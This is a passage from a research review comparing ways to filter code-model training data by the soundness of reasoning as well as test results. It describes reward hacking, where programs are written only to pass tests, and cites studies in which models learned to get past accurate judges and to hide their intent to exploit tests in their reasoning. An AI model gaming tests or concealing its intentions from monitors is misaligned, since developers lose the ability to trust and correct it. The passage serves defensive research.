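The full method beat tests alone by 2.6 points, and by 2.0 and 2.4 points with two other models. Adding only the judge's score was slightly worse than using tests alone, so the benefit depended on uplift, the measure of whether the reasoning helped. Han and colleagues did not try tests and uplift without the judge, so the judge's own contribution is unclear.

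The differences are also small compared with the effects of other settings. Using five programs instead of three to estimate each success rate should make the uplift estimate more accurate, but it lowered the average score from 54.9% to 53.2%. Han and colleagues suggest that averaging over more programs weakened the signal, though chance variation between training runs could also explain the drop.

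Measuring uplift takes a lot of sampling. For eight pieces of reasoning about one problem, the tests require eight programs, and uplift requires up to 27 more, three for each piece of reasoning and three written without any reasoning. A self-training loop could keep only passing samples with positive uplift, but the experiment does not show how well that would work, because it used uplift as a reward instead of a filter.

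### Checking reasoning against execution

A debugger can record what a program did when it ran, and this record is a more objective standard for reasoning than a judge's opinion. In *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) ran existing Python programs on specific inputs and recorded each executed line and the changing values of the variables. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then rewrote each record as a rationale in ordinary language, and they trained smaller models on about 15,000 of these rationales.

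For comparison, the same 32-billion-parameter model wrote its own reasoning and received feedback on whether its final answer was right. OpenAI's o3 checked 200 samples for errors in the intermediate steps. It judged 91.5% of the rationales based on execution records to be correct throughout, compared with 73.0% of those the model had written itself.

The effect on programming was smaller. On the coding part of LiveBench, a collection of tests in several subjects, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 43.2% before training and 44.5% after training on the execution-based rationales. After training on the larger model's own reasoning, it scored 39.3%. Training directly on the execution records lowered the score to 8.3%, so rewriting them in ordinary language was essential.

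This is distillation, and it creates new rationales instead of selecting from existing ones. A self-training loop could use the same records to filter responses. If a model wrote that sorting [4, 4, 1] gives [1, 4], the record would show [1, 4, 4], so the filter could reject the response. NExT's filter does not make this check. Doing so would require running each program with a debugger and, in most cases, using a language model to match sentences to the recorded values.

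*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tests whether a passing answer depended on the reasoning by cutting the reasoning short at different points and checking whether the model can already produce a passing answer. An exploit often needs little reasoning, so an early pass is suspicious. Easy problems can also produce early passes, so a filter would need to account for the difficulty of the problem. Each cut-off point requires at least one more answer from the model.

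### Scoring each step

A judge can also score each step of the reasoning instead of giving one overall score. A judge that does this well can find a false step in an otherwise good rationale. Much of the evidence for this approach comes from mathematics, where a step is often a short calculation that a judge can check separately. But a step in programming may be a design choice whose value only becomes clear once the program is finished.

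The closest evidence on code is the agent experiment that masked harmful steps, where the critic's labels were unreliable. Labelling cost about 13 cents per run, which is affordable for a few thousand runs but adds up when a loop generates many samples per task.

Mistakes by the judge also accumulate over a long rationale. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, and the filter requires every step to pass, it will discard about 40% of sound ten-step rationales. A more lenient rule would keep more of them but let through more real errors.

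### What each check would catch

These checks would catch different problems in the four responses at the start of this section, but each check should keep the response with sound reasoning.

| Check | Lucky guess | Unrelated reasoning | Written for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra hidden tests | Rejects it | Keeps it | Rejects it |
| Judge that reads the reasoning and the program | Rejects it if the judge notices the misreading | Rejects it if the judge compares the two | Rejects it if the judge recognizes the special cases |
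| Agreement with the execution record | Keeps it | Rejects it | Keeps it |
| Uplift on the original three tests | Keeps it if it helps the executor pass | Keeps it if it helps the executor pass | Keeps it if it helps the executor pass |

The execution record can't be used to detect a program written just to pass the tests, because that program does what its reasoning describes. Uplift may also reward exploitation, since telling the executor which outputs the tests expect can help it pass. Checks on reasoning therefore need good hidden tests as well.

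### The case for using only tests

Tests usually take less compute to run than a judge, and persuasive writing cannot change their result. A judge also makes errors. Suppose 10% of passing samples are exploits, and the judge rejects 70% of them along with 20% of the legitimate samples. The share of exploits falls from 10% to 4%, but the filter discards a quarter of the data. On a hard problem with only two or three passing samples, this may leave nothing to train on.

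Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that models trained on a coding task could learn to get past even accurate judges. Khalifa and colleagues describe a 2025 OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues in which a model first exploited tests openly, then learned to hide its intentions in its reasoning while still exploiting them. If developers select reasoning for how honest it looks, they may lose one of the few signs that a model is exploiting the tests.

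Filtered fine-tuning gives a model less opportunity to adapt to a judge, because the samples stay fixed during each round. But repeated rounds can still amplify the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of responses with polished but unsound reasoning and 10% of those with plainly unsound reasoning. If the two kinds are equally common at first and the model fits the accepted responses perfectly, polished ones will outnumber the others by 6 to 1 after one round and by 36 to 1 after two, so the model's reasoning will look better without becoming sounder.

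Developers can also prevent or catch many exploits without judging the model's reasoning. They can block the model's access to the test files, use hidden tests, and compare the files before and after each attempt. In the Countdown-Code environment, comparing files catches every exploit, because a model can cheat only by changing the puzzle or the test.

### The case for selecting on reasoning

Better tests and file checks don't remove faulty reasoning that accompanies correct programs. The GPT-4o-mini experiment suggests that reasoning can change a model's behavior even when every program in the training set is honest. A false explanation can also hide a bug from people who rely on it to review a program, or lead them to change the wrong part.

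The case for selecting by reasoning is strongest in loops that change the prompt between sampling and training. Their developers could use a judge to remove reasoning that refers to a hidden answer or a missing instruction. This task is narrower than judging whether reasoning is sound, so the judge may make fewer mistakes. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, for example, the team could have selected honest responses whose reasoning did not mention the tests. One of the researchers proposed this in the discussion below the post and predicted that it would reduce the effect but not eliminate it.

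The evidence does not yet show how much selecting programs by their reasoning as well as by tests would improve a self-training loop for code. Han and colleagues tested a reasoning reward in reinforcement learning, Jung and colleagues created rationales for distillation, and the step-masking experiment used runs by a stronger model. A direct comparison would start with one model's passing programs and their reasoning, then train one copy of the model on a random selection and another on the same number of samples chosen for their reasoning. Both selections would need the same mix of problems, and the evaluation would need to measure exploitation as well as pass rates.
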